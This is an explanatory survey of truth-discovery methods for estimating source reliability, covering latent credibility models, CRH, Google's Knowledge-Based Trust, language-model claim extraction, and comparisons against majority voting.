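ACCU models only whether a source tends to be right. Pasternack and Roth built four models, each with different assumptions about how sources come to make their claims. The simplest, SimpleLCA, differs from ACCU mainly in that it counts a wrong answer as possible only if some source gave it. For bridge 5, that leaves one possible wrong answer, so support from a source with an accuracy below 0.5 makes an answer less probable. From the same starting point, SimpleLCA gives 1972 a probability of 0.98 in round two, compared to 0.82 for ACCU.

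GuessLCA adds guessing. A source knows and tells the truth with some probability, and otherwise guesses, perhaps by following the crowd. If 90 percent of sources give the right answer, a crowd-follower will be right nine times in ten, so a right answer multiplies the odds that the source knew it by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If 10 percent of sources are right, the factor is 10. A source therefore gets most of its credit for answering hard questions correctly. The model can't represent a source that is systematically wrong, because no source in it can do worse than guess.

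MistakeLCA uses separate probabilities for whether a source intends to tell the truth (H) and whether it knows the truth (D). The source gives the true answer with probability H × D. If D varies by item, it measures how hard each item is. LieLCA also distinguishes a source that knows the truth and says something else from one that doesn't know and guesses.

This comes close to the distinction between trustworthiness and expertise that a single accuracy hides, but the models capture less than their names suggest. Pasternack and Roth give the example of a Wikipedia editor who always enters the population of the metropolitan area instead of the census figure for the city alone. LieLCA would class this as lying, because the editor is consistently wrong in a way that guessing doesn't explain. Such "lies" can still be informative. The metropolitan figure is always higher than the city's, so it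 gives an upper limit on the true answer.

More detailed models also take longer to run. On a dataset of city populations, GuessLCA took 40 seconds and LieLCA took about 20 minutes. The extra parameters can also fit chance patterns in the data, and Pasternack and Roth found that the more elaborate models sometimes did worse for this reason. They recommend choosing the model whose assumptions about how sources behave best fit the sources at hand.

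### Minimising weighted disagreement

Another family of methods minimizes a chosen quantity instead of modeling how the claims arose. *Resolving Conflicts in Heterogeneous Data by Truth Discovery and Source Reliability Estimation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2014) presents CRH, which searches for the truths and source weights that minimize total weighted disagreement. For each source, CRH adds up the distances between its claims and the supposed truths, then multiplies the sum by the source's weight. It then adds the results for all sources. Disagreement with a heavily weighted source adds more to the total, so the best truths lie close to what such sources claimed.

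Without a constraint on the weights, the total could fall without limit as the weights became more negative. CRH therefore requires the sum of e^(−w) over all sources to equal 1, where w is a source's weight. With the truths held fixed, a source's best weight is then minus the logarithm of its share of the total distance. CRH alternates between updating the weights and updating the truths, much as ACCU does.

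CRH can start from the majority's answers on the five bridges, counting 1 when a site's year differs from the current answer and 0 when it matches. S1 and S2 each disagree once, on bridge 5, and the other three sites each disagree three times, for a total of 11. The weights are −ln(1/11) = 2.40 for S1 and S2, and −ln(3/11) = 1.30 for the rest. On bridge 5, the true year now has a total weight of 2 × 2.40 = 4.80 and 1927 has 3 × 1.30 = 3.90, so CRH reverses the majority at the same point as ACCU. It has the same problem as ACCU one step later, when S1 and S2 have no disagreements left and the formula makes their weights infinite.

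This approach is useful because it can measure distance differently for each kind of data. In an example from the CRH paper, three databases list the cities and heights of five people. Two list Joe's city as New York, and the third correctly lists Washington, DC. The cities alone don't clearly show which database is best. But in one of the two databases that list New York, most of the heights are off by 10 centimetres or more, while in the database with the right city, no height is off by more than one centimetre. CRH uses the heights and cities together and chooses Washington.

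### Richer kinds of claim

A single accuracy figure is also too crude for reports that something has happened. The survey by Li and colleagues mentions people who report whether a gas station has run out of fuel. Suppose a driver correctly reports 60 percent of empty stations as empty and wrongly reports 5 percent of the others as empty. The driver's "empty" multiplies the odds that a station is empty by 0.60/0.05 = 12, whereas "not empty" multiplies them by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, so "empty" is much stronger evidence. A model needs separate rates for false positives and false negatives to represent this difference.

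The same two rates help when an item has several true values. If a book has three authors and a bookseller lists only the first, the listing is incomplete but not false, yet ACCU would still count it as a vote against the other two. The Latent Truth Model (LTM) evaluates each author separately and estimates both how often a source's values are right and how many of the true values it leaves out. A bookseller's incomplete listings then do little to reduce the credibility of the names it lists, and leaving out a name is only weak evidence against it. Other items have correct answers at several levels of detail, such as Obama's birthplace (Honolulu, Hawaii and the United States), or no answer at all, such as the death date of someone still alive.

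Exact agreement is too strict a test for numbers, because a number can be nearly right. If a patient is 175 centimetres tall, 176 is close and 185 is not. One solution in the survey treats each source's figure as the truth plus random error, and estimates the typical size of that error for each source. It then averages the figures, weighting each by one over the square of its source's typical error. If a source with a typical error of 2 feet gives 29,029 feet for Mount Everest and one with a typical error of 10 feet gives 29,002, the weights are 0.25 and 0.01 and the estimate is 29,028. In 2009, Dong and colleagues proposed a simpler method, an extension of ACCU that also gives each value part of the votes for similar values. This works for text too, since a source that gives a professor's university as "UW" may mean the University of Wisconsin.

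A source shouldn't be rated less reliable because it makes claims about harder items. An algorithm called 3-Estimates therefore attributes each error partly to the source and partly to the item's difficulty. Other methods estimate a source's accuracy separately for each group of items, so a carpenter can be rated accurate on wood and inaccurate on neurosurgery. Each estimate is then based on fewer claims. Many sources make only one or two claims in total, and for them some methods report a range of plausible accuracies instead of a single figure.

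### Language models as readers and matchers

All these algorithms need each claim to be attached to a data item already and equal values to be written identically. A program that compares text will count "29,029 feet" and "8,848 metres" as a disagreement. Language models can do much of this preparation. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, which uses a language model to break text into simple claims that a fact-checker can verify separately. It extracts a claim only when it has high confidence in the interpretation. It was designed to check the output of other language models, but truth discovery needs the same caution, because a misread sentence looks just like an error by the source.

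*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) applies iterative reliability estimation to social media posts. The system uses a language model to rewrite each claim as a question of the form "Is it true that...?" and looks for answers in the top 20 Google News results. Every data item then has the same two possible answers, which removes the problem of matching values. However, ACCU's extra credit for agreement is lost, because two sources that are wrong on a yes/no question always give the same wrong answer.

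Kucuk, Paton and colleagues (2026), in *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models*, left the whole decision to the language model. They gave it each source's claims about one book, film or flight and asked for the correct values. Some prompts also included an instruction to treat the same value in different formats as one. They compared GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with voting, LTM and two other conventional methods. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of chosen values that are right with the share of right values that the method finds. With its best prompt, the model scored 0.78 on book authors, 0.82 on films and 0.91 on flight times and gates. The best conventional scores were 0.70, 0.80 and 0.82.

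The lead on films is fragile because it comes from the best of 16 prompts, and nine of the others did worse than LTM. The lead on flights is larger, but part of it probably comes from handling different time formats. Sources wrote the same time with and without a date or time zone, and Kucuk and colleagues note that this limits methods that match text exactly. Running the conventional methods on times in a single format would show how much of the lead remains.

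Kucuk and colleagues also tested whether the model was recalling timetables from its training. When they replaced the flight codes with neutral labels, the best score fell only from 0.912 to 0.905, so the model was mostly using the claims in the prompt. The prompts still named the sources, and the model may have used what it had learned about them in training. It had no other way to judge them, because a prompt about one flight contains no record of how accurate the same websites were on other flights. ACCU used such a record to overrule three websites on the fifth bridge. A system could combine the two methods by using the language model to decide which values match and an algorithm that processes all the items to estimate the sources' accuracies.

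## How did Google score the trustworthiness of 119 million web pages?

A program has to read web pages to find out which source gave which value, and it often misreads them. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong and colleagues extended ACCU to allow for misreadings, then gave each web page a Knowledge-Based Trust (KBT) score based on how many of its facts were probably correct. KBT depends on what a page states, not on links as PageRank does.

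### Facts from programs that misread

The facts came from a Google project presented a year earlier in *Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014). By July 2014, Knowledge Vault had run 16 extraction programs, or extractors, on more than two billion pages and collected 2.8 billion facts. Each fact is a triple of subject, predicate and object, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). The subject and predicate make up the data item, and the object is its value.

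*Machine Knowledge* (2020), a textbook on building such collections, lists four kinds of content the extractors read: running text, pages that lay out labels and values in a regular pattern, tables, and annotations that site owners add by hand. For text and regular layouts, the training examples came from Freebase, a large public database of facts, many of which people had checked. These extractors learned how pages express a relation from pages that mention pairs of things Freebase already linked.

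An extractor can make mistakes in finding the words that express a fact, matching each name to the right person or thing, and choosing the predicate. For example, the pattern "A, the president of B" gives A's nationality if B is a country, but not if B is a company. In *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) studied an older version of the data from 12 extractors, whose accuracy ranged from 9 to 78 percent. They examined 25 false triples and found that only one had been stated on the web page. The sample is small, but the result is lopsided enough to show that most errors came from the extractors.

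Such errors can make a false claim look popular. Dong's slides, *Knowledge Fusion and Knowledge-Based Trust*, show 2,481 extractions that gave Obama's nationality as USA and 2,087 that gave it as Kenya. One of the Kenya extractions came from a Ugandan news story in which Obama commented on a Kenyan election. If the algorithm treated that extraction as the news site's own claim, it would lower the site's trust score for an error the site didn't make.

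### Two hidden layers

Dong and colleagues illustrate their solution with eight pages and five extractors, E1 to E5. The second column, which the algorithm can't access, shows what each page actually states about Obama's nationality.

| Page | States | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | USA | USA | USA | USA | USA | Kenya |
| 2 | USA | USA | USA | USA | N. America | – |
| 3 | USA | USA | – | USA | N. America | – |
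| 4 | USA | USA | – | USA | Kenya | – |
| 5 | Kenya | Kenya | Kenya | Kenya | Kenya | Kenya |
| 6 | Kenya | Kenya | – | Kenya | USA | – |
| 7 | nothing | – | – | Kenya | – | Kenya |
| 8 | nothing | – | – | – | – | Kenya |

Their earlier method treated every combination of page and extractor as a separate source. In this example, 12 sources support USA and 12 support Kenya, which is a tie. The method also can't give page 1 its own score, because it counts E5's misreading and E1's correct reading as claims by different sources.

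The new model has two layers of unknowns, first whether a page really states a given triple and then which value is true. To estimate the first, it needs each extractor's recall (R), which is the probability that the extractor reports a triple the page states, and the probability (Q) that it reports a triple the page doesn't state. If the extractor reports the triple, the model multiplies the odds that the page states it by R/Q. If not, the model multiplies those odds by (1−R)/(1−Q). The logarithms of these two factors are the extractor's presence vote and absence vote.

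| | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, R | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| False report rate, Q | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Presence vote | 4.6 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Absence vote | −4.6 | −0.7 | −4.5 | −0.15 | 0 |

If E1 doesn't report a triple, that is strong evidence that the page doesn't state it. An omission by E2 is only weak evidence, because E2 misses half of what pages state. E5 is as likely to report a triple that is absent from a page as one that is present, so the model gives its reports no weight.

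The model calculates Q from recall (R) and precision (P), the share of the triples an extractor reports that are actually on the page. By Bayes' rule, Q = γ/(1−γ) × (1−P)/P × R, where γ is the probability that a page states a given triple before any extractor has read it. If γ is 0.25, E3's precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.99 give Q = 1/3 × 0.15/0.85 × 0.99, or about 0.06.

The model adds the presence votes of E1 to E4 and E5's absence vote to find the probability that page 1 states "USA". The total is 11.7. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability is 1/(1 + e^−11.7), which is almost exactly 1. Only E4 extracts "USA" from page 6, so the total there is 0.4 − 4.6 − 0.7 − 4.5 = −9.4, and the probability is close to zero. E3 and E5 both extract "Kenya" from page 7, but the absence votes of the other three bring the total to −2.65 and the probability to about 0.07.

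The second layer applies ACCU to what the pages probably state. Pages 1 to 4 state USA, and pages 5 and 6 state Kenya. Dong and colleagues assume every page has an accuracy of 0.6 and there are ten false values, so each page multiplies the score of the value it states by 10 × 0.6/0.4 = 15. USA gets 15⁴ = 50,625, Kenya gets 15² = 225, and the nine values that no page states get 1 each. Dividing by the total gives USA a probability of 0.995 and Kenya 0.004.

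This example treats the extractors' rates as known. In practice, the algorithm starts every extractor at 0.8 for R and 0.2 for Q, and every page at an accuracy of 0.8. It also multiplies each page's vote by the probability that the page states the value, so a doubtful reading counts for less. Even from this start, the first round would give USA a probability of 0.94. Page 5 supplies five of the 12 extractions of Kenya, but a page counts for at most one full vote, however many extractors read it.

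The first layer also assumes that the extractors err independently, so it has the same weakness as a vote among websites. Dong and colleagues had already found in the older data that some extractors shared the software that matched names to entities. A triple was generally more likely to be true if more extractors reported it, but accuracy dropped sharply between eight extractors and nine. They attribute the drop mainly to correlations among extractors.

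### From facts to a page's score

As in ACCU, a page's accuracy is the average probability that its values are true, but each value is weighted by the probability that the page states it. In an example from Dong's slides, ten triples have a plain average of 0.70 and a weighted average of 0.73. One triple has a 0.2 chance of being true, but it hardly lowers the weighted average because it has only a 0.1 chance of being on the page.

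The algorithm then updates its estimates of each extractor's precision and recall. Precision is the average probability that pages state the triples the extractor reported from them. Recall is the extractor's share of all the triples that pages probably state. The algorithm then repeats the cycle with the new page accuracies and the new precision and recall estimates.

From the third round, the algorithm also uses its estimate of the truth to revise its estimate of what a page states. Once it is almost certain that USA is correct, the probability that page 7 states "Kenya" falls from about 0.07 to 0.04. Without this step, the final probabilities matched the actual share of true triples less closely. But if a page states a falsehood and the extractors give only weak evidence of it, this step can lead the algorithm to discount the statement and overestimate the page's accuracy.

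### Pages with too few facts

Knowledge Vault found fewer than five triples at 74 percent of web addresses. Suppose a page has one triple, about a data item that no other page mentions. With a starting accuracy of 0.8 and ten false values, the triple gets a factor of 40 and the ten other values get 1 each, so the triple's probability is 40/50 = 0.8. The page's new accuracy is then also 0.8, the same value assumed at the start, and further rounds will never change it.

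Dong and colleagues dealt with this by merging small sources. The smallest possible source is one predicate on one page, such as the birth dates on a particular page. If a source has fewer than five triples, the algorithm merges it with the site's other pages for the same predicate, and then with the rest of the site if the result is still too small. For example, three sources on one site that cover birth dates, birthplaces and gender, with two triples each, would become one source with six. When they lowered the minimum from five triples to two, the calibration error rose by 29 percent. However, merging can give an inaccurate page a good score because the rest of its site is accurate.

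At the other extreme, 26 addresses each produced more than 50,000 triples, many of them misreadings. The algorithm randomly splits any source with more than 10,000 triples into smaller ones. The only purpose of the split is to save computing time, and it made each round about three times as fast.

### How well the estimates matched Freebase

To test the method, Dong and colleagues counted a triple as true if Freebase contained it, and as false if Freebase had only other values for the same data item. They left out triples Freebase had no information about. They also counted impossible triples as false, such as one giving an athlete's weight as over 1,000 pounds. These rules labelled 1.3 billion triples, 11.5 percent of them as true.

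They then compared the model with the earlier one-layer method. Each method started either from default values or from accuracies calculated with the Freebase labels. The table shows the square loss (lower is better), the average squared difference between a triple's estimated probability and its actual value, which is 1 if the triple is true and 0 if it is false.

| Method | Default start | Freebase start |
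|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.131 | 0.063 |
| Two layers | 0.105 | 0.054 |
| Two layers, with merging and splitting | 0.090 | 0.059 |

Starting from Freebase helped more than adding the second layer, since the older method with that start did much better than the new method without it. Without merging or labels, the two-layer model's probabilities were no better than giving every triple a probability of 0.115, which would produce a square loss of about 0.10. This comparison is rough because the model gave no probability for 15 percent of the triples. The model still ranked triples usefully, putting true ones above false ones far more often than chance would.

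The gain from Freebase may also be overstated, because the starting accuracies came from the same labels that Dong and colleagues used to score the results. This favors sources with only a few triples, whose starting accuracies nearly reveal the answers. In their earlier study, using a small share of the labels helped only slightly. On a measure of ranking where 1 is perfect, the score rose from 0.499 with no labels to 0.511 with a tenth of them and 0.589 with all of them.

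These tests measure whether the model can recognise true triples. They can't check its page scores, because nobody had a list of pages with known accuracy. Dong and colleagues could check those scores only in a simulation, with ten sources and up to ten extractors. As they added extractors, the one-layer method's estimates of source accuracy got considerably worse, while the two-layer model's estimates stayed about as good as before. The simulated extractors made independent errors, as the model assumes, but the errors of real extractors were not always independent.

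### High scores and low PageRank

Each of 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites had at least five triples that the model classified as correctly extracted. These were about 6 percent of the pages and a fifth of the sites in the data. Just over half of those sites scored above 0.8. The most common score was 0.8, which is also the default starting accuracy, so some sites may have had too little evidence to change their score.

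In a random sample of 2,000 websites, KBT was almost unrelated to PageRank. Dong and colleagues then took 100 sites with a KBT above 0.9 and checked ten triples from each by hand. They called a site trustworthy if its facts weren't mostly trivial and at least nine triples were true, at least nine were correctly extracted and at least nine were relevant to the site's subject. Eighty-five sites passed, and only 20 of those had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. KBT can evidently find accurate sites that few others link to.

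Of the 15 sites that failed, 12 had too many trivial facts, two were off topic, and two had too many extraction errors, with one site failing on two counts. None failed because of false facts. But the check covered only high-scoring sites, so it can't show how many accurate sites received low scores. According to Dong's slides, about 95 of the 100 sites consisted mainly of data in a regular layout, so the result is also weak evidence about sites made up of ordinary prose.

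The 15 gossip websites in the bottom half of the KBT scores were not necessarily wrong about most facts, since a site could be there with a score of 0.79. The extractors were also bad at reading prose. In the older data, the two that worked on general web text were right 18 and 36 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for one that read only Wikipedia. According to the slides, undetected extraction errors gave some good sources low scores. Other low scores reflected real errors. Question-and-answer sites often scored badly, and one Yahoo Answers page gave New Zealand as the home country of the actress Catherine Zeta-Jones, who was born in Wales.

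### What the score doesn't measure

A site can earn a high KBT by stating facts that are easy to get right. A website about Hindi films that gives the language of every film will be right thousands of times, but this doesn't show that its release dates are reliable. Dong and colleagues suggest giving less weight to predicates that nearly always have the same value and leaving out facts unrelated to a site's main subject, such as the countries and cities in a directory of South American businesses. Without such changes, a site owner could raise the site's score by adding easy facts.

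KBT also treats a site that scrapes its facts from another as an independent source, because nobody had scaled copy detection to billions of pages. Like ACCU, it allows each data item only one true value. According to Dong's slides, this assumption often fails but is useful for filtering out noise.

KBT's biggest gap is that it can check only the relations that Freebase had already defined, such as birthplaces and nationalities, because Knowledge Vault extracted no others. In Communications of the ACM's *True or False?*, the media scholar Bryan Murley imagines 100 to 200 sites all reporting that a television presenter has been fired, and asks which is the most credible. KBT could rank the sites by their other facts, but accuracy about birth dates is weak evidence that a site reports news well.

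### Did Google Search use it?

No public document shows that Google has used KBT to rank search results. Soon after the paper appeared, John Mueller of Google said that it was "just a research paper" and that the company was not using it in rankings (Search Engine Roundtable, 2015, *Google: We Are Not Using Facts For Search Engine Ranking Now*). A Google spokesperson also told Communications of the ACM that there were no specific plans to put it into products. In *How Google Fights Disinformation* (2019), Google stated that its ranking system does not identify whether content is factually accurate, and named PageRank as its best-known signal of trustworthiness.

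The closest thing to KBT that Google has described is a check on featured snippets, the short answers at the top of some results pages. In August 2022, Google announced that a language model called MUM could check whether the highlighted answer agreed with other high-quality sources, even if they used different words. This check evaluates one answer, whereas KBT uses many facts to score a source. The check also relies on an existing judgment of which sources are high quality. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Does Google Search Know What Is Reliable Information* (2024), Google's Danny Sullivan mentions this idea of consensus and adds that Google has systems that "try to detect if content has reliable information", but doesn't explain how they work.

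In notes that the US Department of Justice published as an exhibit in its antitrust case against Google, a Google engineer describes a quality score that depends largely on the website and not on the query. One input is PageRank, which measures a page's distance from a known good source. But according to the September 2025 ruling, as Search Engine Roundtable quotes it, most of the quality signal comes "from the webpage itself". That could include a check of the page's facts, but it could equally refer to writing style or layout.

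### Would language models extend the coverage?

Knowledge Vault produced far fewer reliable facts than its developers had hoped. *Generations of Knowledge Graphs* (Dong, 2023) reports that 100 million triples had a probability above 0.9, and that 94 million of these came from pages with a regular layout. Google's Knowledge Graph, the database behind the information panels in its search results, had 18 billion triples at the time. Dong (2014) said in a talk, also called *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, that the Knowledge Graph required 99 percent accuracy. Dong concluded in 2023 that combining a few well-kept databases might be the most effective way to collect such facts.

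Language models remove one cause of the narrow coverage, because a system such as Claimify needs no fixed list of relations. But a claim that appears on only one page still can't be compared with other sources. Using a single language model would also remove the disagreements between extractors that allow KBT to detect misreadings. Several models could restore those disagreements, if they don't all make the same mistakes. How many more pages KBT could score with language models is an open question. One way to find out would be to run both kinds of extractor on the same random sample of pages and count how many pages yield, with each, at least five correctly read facts that other sources also cover.

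## Does joint estimation beat a majority vote, and when does it settle on the wrong answer?

KBT's page scores had no answer key, so smaller collections with known answers are a fairer test of whether estimating reliability beats counting votes. When sources err independently and answer many questions, estimating reliability usually beats the majority vote by a few percentage points. On real data the gain often disappears, and several well-known methods do worse than the vote.

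### Tests against a plain vote

Berti-Equille simulated the ideal case, with 13 independent sources whose accuracies ranged from 0.30 to 0.92. On 160 questions, the majority vote was right 97.8 percent of the time and Dawid and Skene's method was right 99.2 percent of the time, so their method made nearly two thirds fewer errors.

*Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) compared methods on data collected in 2011 from 55 stock websites and 38 flight websites. The true answers came from a vote among five well-known financial sites for stocks and from the airlines' own websites for flights. On one day's data, only five of 15 methods beat a majority vote on stocks, and only four did on flights. The best method for stocks raised the share of right answers from 90.8 to 93.0 percent, which only matched the best single website. The best method for flights raised it from 86.4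 to 94.3 percent, mainly by detecting copied values. Without copy detection, ACCU stayed within a percentage point of the majority vote on both datasets.

Li and colleagues then gave each method the sources' measured accuracies, so that it didn't have to estimate them. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

| Method | Stocks, estimated | Stocks, measured | Flights, estimated | Flights, measured |
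|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 90.8 | – | 86.4 | – |
| TruthFinder | 91.1 | 92.3 | 79.3 | 95.7 |
| ACCU | 89.9 | 91.0 | 86.8 | 91.0 |

When given measured source accuracies, every method beat the majority vote on both datasets. Weighted voting is therefore sound, and the problem is estimating the weights. These figures are an upper limit, though, because Li and colleagues measured the accuracies using the same answers they used to score the results.

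*Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017) compared 17 methods on crowdsourced labels. The table below gives the percentage of correct answers for majority vote, for an EM method that estimates one accuracy per worker, and for Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates a set of error rates for each worker.

| Task | Answers per item | Vote | One accuracy | Table of error rates |
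|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two products the same? | 3 | 89.7 | 92.8 | 93.7 |
| Is a tweet positive about a company? | 20 | 93.3 | 95.1 | 96.0 |
| How relevant is a document? | 4.9 | 54.2 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| How adult is a website? | 8.4 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.1 |

The table of error rates helps with product comparisons because workers make one kind of mistake more often than the other. They need to spot only one difference to tell that two products differ, but they have to check every feature to confirm that the products are the same. A single accuracy figure for each worker can't represent this imbalance, as with the drivers' reports about gas stations.

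On the website ratings, no method beat the majority vote by even half a point. The average worker was right 65 percent of the time, but the vote was right on 36 percent of items. Either the workers who gave most of the answers were much worse than the rest, or workers tended to choose the same wrong labels. On a numerical task, rating the emotion in a text from −100 to 100, the plain average had the smallest typical error, 12.0 points. Three methods that weighted the workers were typically off by 12.2 to 16.4 points.

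*Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) found the same pattern on many real datasets, where the majority vote beat most of the elaborate models and lost only narrowly to the best. It notes that employers usually collect five or more labels per item and that crowdsourcing platforms already screen their workers. Both practices leave fewer errors for the weights to correct.

Recent tests on language models have given similar results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) combined the verdicts of nine models on four datasets. Majority vote scored 72.0, 77.7, 88.7 and 92.7 percent, and Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7, 77.6, 89.5 and 92.7. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) reports better results than either from new methods that also use statistics on how pairs of models answer. When Berti-Equille rebuilt two of these methods from their equations, neither was significantly better than the vote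 on any of four benchmarks, and both were significantly worse on one.

### What agreement can reveal

Agreement between sources can reveal how accurate they are, up to a point. Suppose three sources answer the same yes/no questions independently, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the two most accurate agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent of questions. The most and least accurate agree on 66 percent, and the two least accurate on 62 percent.

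A source with accuracy A has an edge of 2A − 1 over a coin flip. For any pair of sources, twice the agreement rate minus one equals the product of their edges. Here the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that include the best source and dividing by the third gives the square of its edge, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Its edge is either 0.8 or −0.8, so its accuracy is either 0.9 or 0.1.

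The claims alone can't distinguish this solution from its mirror image, in which every good source is rated as bad. With four possible labels, Dawid and Skene's model has 24 equivalent solutions, one for each way of renaming the hidden categories, so a program needs an outside rule to choose one. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the model to yes/no verdicts from language models, chooses the solution that agrees better with the majority vote. If most sources are wrong more often than right, that rule selects the mirror image and ranks the worst sources highest.

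Poor initial estimates can also lead a method to settle on a solution that fits the claims less well than another one. In the document task above, the method with one accuracy per worker scored six points below the vote. When Zheng and colleagues started it from workers' simulated scores on 20 questions with known answers, its score rose from 48.2 to 55.2 percent, just above the vote. Much of the loss therefore came from the starting point, although the simulation drew on the same workers' answers and may overstate the improvement.

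Sources with few claims are a separate problem because their agreement rates are mostly noise. If a source's true agreement rate is 62 percent, the rate measured on 20 shared questions is typically off by 11 points in either direction, so a fairly good source can easily look no better than chance. With 2,000 shared questions, the typical error is about one point. Most workers in Zheng and colleagues' datasets answered only a few questions. *AGORA* (2026), a paper on combining ratings from language models, describes the same problem mathematically: with limited data, the loss of Dawid and Skene's method includes the error in its estimates of each judge. A plain average avoids this error because it doesn't estimate the judges' quality, so it can be more accurate even when the judges differ in quality.

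### The price of using other questions

Joint estimation lets a source's answer to one question affect the verdict on another. Singleton and Booth (2022), in *Towards an axiomatic approach to truth discovery*, prove that any method has to choose between this and some other attractive property. They consider four:

- Symmetry: the ranking doesn't depend on the names of sources, answers or questions.
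- Monotonicity: an answer moves up when another source supports it.
- Independence: the ranking of answers to a question depends only on claims about that question.
- Coherence: a source whose claims are more believable ranks higher, and so does a claim whose sources are more trustworthy.

Their example has four people labelling two images. Sam and Tom (the names are added here) give different labels for image 1, and nobody else labels it. On image 2, Tom and the other two people agree, and Sam gives a different label. Independence and symmetry require the labels for image 1 to tie, while Tom's label for image 2 ranks above Sam's because it has more support. Tom has done as well as Sam on one image and better on the other, so coherence requires Tom to rank as more trustworthy. But coherence then requires Tom's label for image 1 to rank above Sam's, which contradicts the tie.

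So no method can have all four properties. Voting lacks only coherence. Singleton and Booth would give up independence instead, and require only that claims not affect one another when no chain of shared sources and questions connects them. Their choice is right if a source's record on one question is informative about the next, but several of the failures on real data occur because it isn't.

ACCU can give a source's claims the wrong weight when the source's accuracy varies by subject. Suppose a website is right about 95 percent of share prices and half of financial ratios, and gives equal numbers of each, so its overall accuracy is 72.5 percent. With ten possible wrong values, ACCU multiplies the odds of any value the site reports by 26, when it should multiply them by 190 for a price and 10 for a ratio. Bloomberg's accuracy in the stock data was 83 percent, possibly because it defined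 some ratios differently from other sites. Keeping a separate accuracy for each type of data raised one version of ACCU from 91.3 to 92.9 percent on stocks. On flights, it lowered the score from 84.4 to 83.3 percent on the day that Li and colleagues examined closely, but raised the average over the month from 86.6 to 95.6 percent.

A method that ignores dates can't distinguish an outdated value from a mistake. One stock website stopped updating on 1 June 2011 and had an accuracy of 0.06 in July, though its prices had presumably been right once. Such a method can also underrate the best source. When a company replaces its chief executive, the first site to report the change is outvoted by all the sites that haven't yet updated, so its estimated reliability falls. Making the date part of the data item prevents this if the sources give dates.

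**Some questions have several right answers.** About 46 percent of the conflicts that Li and colleagues checked in the stock data came from ambiguity. A dividend, for example, may cover a quarter, half a year or a year, and each site can be right by its own definition. ACCU's probabilities add up to one, so a book's three true authors can't all score above a third. Lowering the threshold for accepting a name would let in false names for other books. *Discovering Multiple Truths with a Hybrid Model* (2017) instead selects the true values one at a time and, after each one, estimates the probability that there are no more.

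**Hard questions.** Li and colleagues examined 20 errors in the best results on flight data, and in 7 of them more than half of the websites gave the wrong value. Sources that get such a question right lose credit for disagreeing. Modelling how hard each question is doesn't necessarily help. In GLAD, one of the methods that Zheng and colleagues tested, the accuracy of a worker with positive quality falls towards one half, the rate for guessing, as yes/no questions get harder, but never below it. The model therefore can't represent a question that misleads good workers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, so no weighting of their votes could have recovered the right answer. On 22 of those items, fewer than half of the human annotators had agreed on a label, so the official answer was itself doubtful.

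### What a few known answers can fix

An anchor, a question with a known answer, is most useful for choosing between mirror-image solutions. Suppose one solution gives five sources an accuracy of 0.9 and its mirror image gives them 0.1. On one anchor, four sources are right and one is wrong. The probability of this is 0.9⁴ × 0.1 under the first solution and 0.1⁴ × 0.9 under the second, a ratio of 729 to 1. A single anchor can therefore be enough to choose the right solution, unless most of the sources get it wrong. If two were right and three wrong, the anchor would favour the mirror image by 9 to 1. Using a handful of anchors makes choosing the wrong solution much less likely.

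Once a method has the right orientation, extra anchors often add little. Berti-Equille fixed between 1 and 20 percent of the answers in advance, and accuracy on the remaining questions changed by at most 0.02. Each anchor adds one observation to a source's record, which has little effect on a record of 160. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, starting from workers' scores on known questions helped most methods on the product task, which had three answers per item, but hardly any on the tweet task, which had 20 per item.

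The same labels can be more useful for choosing a single source. Berti-Equille used 20 labelled questions to estimate which of 13 AI agents was best, and relying on that choice got 80.5 percent right on one benchmark, compared with 71.1 percent for a method that combined all 13 without labels. This works when one source is clearly best and answers every question, but websites seldom cover everything. Google Finance, the most accurate of the well-known stock sites at 94 percent, covered 82 percent of the data items.

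Anchors also show whether a method's probabilities match how often its values are true. Li and colleagues found that TruthFinder put the average accuracy of the stock sites at 0.97, about 0.12 too high, while most other methods underestimated it. If a developer checks 100 random values that a method rated at about 0.9 and only 70 are true, such ratings can be lowered to about 0.7. The Freebase starting values also improved KBT's probabilities. Li and colleagues suggest taking starting accuracies from items on which sources largely agree, which requires no extra checking. But those items are mostly easy, so they are a poor guide to which sources are right on the hard ones.

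### Trusting sources that agree with us

People rarely have thousands of answers from the same sources to compare. They often judge a source by whether its claims fit what they already believe, and Collins and colleagues discuss two Bayesian models in which this is rational.

In the model of the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable source reports the truth, and an unreliable one makes a claim half the time, whether or not it is true. Suppose a listener gives a source a 0.5 probability of being reliable and a claim a 0.1 probability of being true. If the source makes the claim, the probability that the source is reliable falls to (0.5 × 0.1)/(0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.17, but the probability that the claim is true rises to 0.25. If the listener had instead given the claim a probability of 0.9, the probability that the source is reliable would rise to 0.64.

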